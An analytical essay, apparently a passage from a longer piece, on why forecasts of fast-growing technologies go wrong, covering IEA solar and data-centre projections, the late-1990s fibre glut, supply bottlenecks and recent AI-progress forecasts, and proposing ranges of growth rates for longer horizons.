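In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the IEA's successive projections with actual installations. The agency's main scenario projected that yearly installations would stay near their latest level. When installations rose, the next edition projected that they would stay near the new, higher level.

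This error starts small and compounds. If installations are 100 GW this year and grow 25% a year, a flat forecast is 20% too low for next year. Over the next five years, it predicts a total of 500 GW, while the true total is about 1,030 GW.

On a logistic curve, the yearly gain is roughly constant only around the midpoint. A forecaster who predicts each year that installations will stay constant is therefore implying each time that the midpoint has just arrived. Sandberg and colleagues' refitted epidemic curves had the same error.

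The IEA's short-range forecasts were also too low. It expected new solar capacity to fall to just over 90 GW in 2020, but the actual figure was much higher (PV Tech, *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*). In May 2021, the agency raised its six-month-old growth forecast for wind and solar by 25% (Evans, 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). At that point it expected 162 GW of new solar capacity in 2022. By 2025, yearly additions were approaching 600 GW (pv magazine, 2025, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*).

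The IEA's yearly outlooks contain scenarios, and IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2024* reproduces the agency's warning that none of them is a forecast. A scenario that leaves out future policies will be too low if governments keep adding support. But this does not excuse the errors for 2020 and 2021, which came from reports that contained forecasts.

A journal study of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. Total demand usually changes by only a few percent a year, so its current level is a good guide to the near future.

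The IEA's newer solar projections are fairly flat again. Its 2025 outlook projects average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency may be right this time, since yearly additions must stop growing at some point and policy changes in China and the United States could plausibly cause a pause. Still, its record is a good reason to doubt the lower figure.

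Flight's description of daily AI use as stable was a similar error, because the number of daily users was already growing.

### Today's growth rate: computers and optical fibre

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet already used about 13% of US electricity and could use half within a decade. That would require their share to grow about 14% a year.

Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked Huber and Mills's starting figure by adding up the equipment in use and the power each kind drew. They arrived at about 3% of electricity use. Even if that share had grown as fast as Huber and Mills expected, it would have reached only 12% in ten years.

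Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says the coal industry claimed that computers would use half of US electricity by 2020. Data centres used about 4.5% in 2024, and adding computers in homes and offices would not bring the total close to half. Lovins blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants, but other causes also contributed, including the deregulation of electricity markets.

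Telecoms companies made a similar mistake with optical fibre. In the late 1990s, many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had only doubled each year since then. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16.

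Telecom companies laid cable for internet traffic to grow faster than it did. New equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so they needed less fibre than they had planned. By one widely quoted estimate, only about 3% of the installed fibre was in use in 2002. Traffic continued to double every year or so, but that was too slow to save companies such as Global Crossing, which went bankrupt that January. AI companies could likewise build too many data centres even if AI use keeps growing quickly.

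Efficiency gains can also let data centres do much more work with little more electricity. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that the work done by the world's data centres rose about sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of work must have fallen by nearly 20% a year. Servers improved, operators ran more programs on each one, and work moved from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres. A forecaster who expected energy use to grow as fast as work would have predicted almost 1,200 TWh for 2018.

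But a 2018 forecast that data centres' energy use would stay flat would soon have proved too low. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, it grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, when it reached 415 TWh.

### Today's bottleneck: chips and silicon

During 2026, TSMC raised its revenue growth forecast from close to 30% to 44% without opening a new 3-nanometre factory, partly because it was getting more wafers out of its existing lines.

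High prices encourage suppliers to run existing factories harder, as TSMC did. They also make substitutes worthwhile, which is why data-centre developers turned to piston engines and fuel cells when gas turbines sold out. Eventually, new factories open. A forecaster can therefore rely on a bottleneck for about as long as it takes to build more of whatever is scarce, but a longer forecast needs a reason why supply won't have grown by then.

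During a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, its open-market price passed $400 a kilogram in 2008. Some panel makers expected the shortage to last and signed long contracts at high prices. By the end of 2009, the price had fallen by more than 80%, as new factories opened and the financial crisis reduced demand, and these companies later struggled to honour their contracts. Buyers of memory chips took a similar risk when they signed contracts for 2027 and 2028.

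Suppliers tend to add too much capacity because they all respond to the same shortage. Suppose demand is 120 units a year and factories can make only 100. Three companies each build a factory to fill the 20-unit gap, and two years later capacity is 160 units. If demand has grown 10% a year, it has reached only 145, so about 9% of capacity is idle.

Some bottlenecks, such as the shortage of power lines, last longer than this reasoning suggests. Manufacturers may also refuse to expand because they remember the last glut. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter writer who peer-reviewed the IEA's 2025 report on AI says makers of transformers, turbines and memory are cautious about adding capacity, and expects few new factories in the short term.

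Clearing one bottleneck often exposes another. AI companies were first short of packaging and data-centre power, and then of wafers and memory. Grid capacity may be next. Each shortage could end on schedule while computing as a whole remained scarce. But the supply of AI computing roughly doubled every year during these shortages. That growth rate already includes the effect of bottlenecks, so it is a better basis for a forecast than whichever input is scarcest today.

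### Today's announced plans: demand in Texas

Companies had asked to connect 41 GW of new demand to the Texas grid by early 2024 and 99 GW by February 2025, according to Lovins. By April 2026, ERCOT, the grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, about ten times the early 2024 total, but the state's record demand was still the 85.5 GW set in August 2023.

This is only a rough test, because peak demand depends on the weather and many of the projects were meant to open later. ERCOT did not expect all of them to open. In early 2025 it forecast a peak of 148 GW in 2030, an increase of about 63 GW. Even so, a forecaster who assumed every project would open as requested would have expected a large rise by 2026.

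Plans are more reliable when their owners have spent a lot on them. Once construction has started, a project is much more likely to open, though it may still be late.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with Todd's own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

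| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (the AI 2027 scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Score on the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
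| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes unusually fast AI progress, yet its revenue figure was too low. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated gains in test scores as fixed steps. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a forecaster may expect another 2 points, but another doubling would add 4. The flat forecasts for solar power contained the same mistake.

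Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including claims that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also too few to show much.

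Some of Todd's measures concern AI's abilities, which don't directly show how widely it has spread. The figures for revenue and work tasks are more relevant here, and both were higher than most forecasters had expected. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd has found none so far. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

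The results cover a single period of fast growth. Someone checking internet traffic forecasts at the end of 1996 would also have found the cautious ones too low, just before growth slowed.

### The IEA's projections for data centres

The IEA has barely changed its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, 950 TWh in April 2026 and about 1,000 TWh in November 2026.

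The first two figures are directly comparable because both come from the agency's Base Case, its central projection, which depends mainly on how many servers the industry expects to ship. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the third to the Stated Policies Scenario in the World Energy Outlook. The outlook defines its scenarios by what governments do, while the Base Case also makes assumptions about AI's progress and the supply of equipment. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) also gives the November figure as approximate. The increase of about 5% could therefore come from rounding or the different scenario as easily as from a change in the agency's expectations.

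An older IEA forecast is not comparable with the agency's later figures for data centres alone, because it includes cryptocurrencies. In January 2024, the agency expected data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies to use just over 800 TWh in 2026, with a range of 620 to 1,050, as quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). It put their use in 2022 at 460 TWh, more than the 415 TWh it later gave for data centres alone in 2024. If data centres' electricity use grows as fast in 2026 as in 2025, it will reach about 570 TWh, and cryptocurrencies would have to use around 230 TWh to bring the total to 800. The central forecast was probably too high, but actual use may still fall within the range.

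A projection can stay the same for years and still be wrong. So far, only one year of results can be compared with the IEA's Base Case. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, which the IEA considers in line with its projections. This is weak evidence that the Base Case is right, because projections that diverge later are close together in the first year.

In the IEA's Base Case, growth in AI's electricity use slows sharply. Use in AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. If it kept growing at 50% a year, it would rise more than sevenfold over the same period.

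*The IEA Weighs in* notes that the only significant revision in April 2026 was to lower the near-term part of the Lift-Off Case, which assumes faster AI adoption and fewer obstacles to building. The IEA's main reason is bottlenecks. This is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next two years or so, and longer where data centres depend on new power lines. It is less convincing for 2030, because the chip and memory factories that companies are building now should be open by then.

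Recent construction also suggests that the IEA's projection is too low. Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years would add about 59 GW of constant demand worldwide, or 12 GW a year. Goldman Sachs expects the United States alone to add 18 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026, which would draw 10 to 13.5 GW once full, at the average rates of use the IEA cites. American construction at that pace could therefore account for nearly all of the projected global growth. New data centres take time to fill, and some replace older ones, but these factors seem unlikely to hold the total to 1,000 TWh unless construction slows.

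The IEA's range is more useful than its central figure. In April 2025, its four cases for data centre electricity use in 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption was slow and data centres faced local obstacles, to more than 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case.

### What to rely on at each horizon

The number of projects under construction is the best guide to data-centre capacity over the next one to two years, because most projects that will open in that time have visibly started. Forecasters then have to allow for delays, for example by using the share of past projects that opened on time. In the 2026 dispute over late data centres, the firm that counted building work on satellite images estimated total capacity more accurately.

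The same method works further ahead for things that take longer to build, such as chip factories and gas power stations. But it predicts only supply. In 1999, someone who counted the fibre cables under construction could have predicted how much fibre there would be in 2001, but not how much people would need.

Forecasts more than about two years ahead need a range of growth rates and ceilings. A simple range runs from no further growth to growth at the latest known rate. This range can be tested on the cases above. For solar, the upper rate is the average growth from 2010 to 2019, about 22% a year. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the range starts from a combined $28 billion, and the upper rate is OpenAI's threefold yearly growth in late 2025.

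| Case | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' share of US electricity, ten years after 1999 | 3–12% | Data centres alone still only 4.5% in 2024 |
| Growth in internet traffic, 1996–2000 | 1 to 25,000 times | About 16 times |
| Data centres' electricity use in 2018, growing at most as fast as their work | 194 to almost 1,200 TWh | 205 TWh |
| New solar capacity in 2025, forecast from 2019 | 109–360 GW | Nearly 600 GW |
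| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $28–84 billion | $100 billion by July |

The range would have prevented the three forecasts that were too high, but it would have missed both outcomes that were higher than expected, because growth sped up. Solar additions grew about 33% a year after 2019. The top of a range therefore has to allow for growth faster than the latest rate.

One way to widen the range is to allow for two years' worth of growth in each year. The top of the range would then be about 1,200 GW for solar and $252 billion for revenue, which covers both outcomes. This allowance is based on only two cases whose results are already known, so it may not be right for the next one. The resulting ranges are very wide but can still help with decisions. A telecoms company that had seen a range of 1 to 25,000 times for traffic growth would have had good reason not to borrow on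 the assumption that traffic would reach the top of that range.

Outside evidence about the ceiling can narrow the range of forecasts. In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, and the share was rising by about 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, adoption would reach a ceiling of 70% in less than a year, or one of 95% in just over three years. The amount of AI that each person uses has no obvious limit, so forecasts of computing demand need a much wider range than forecasts of user numbers.
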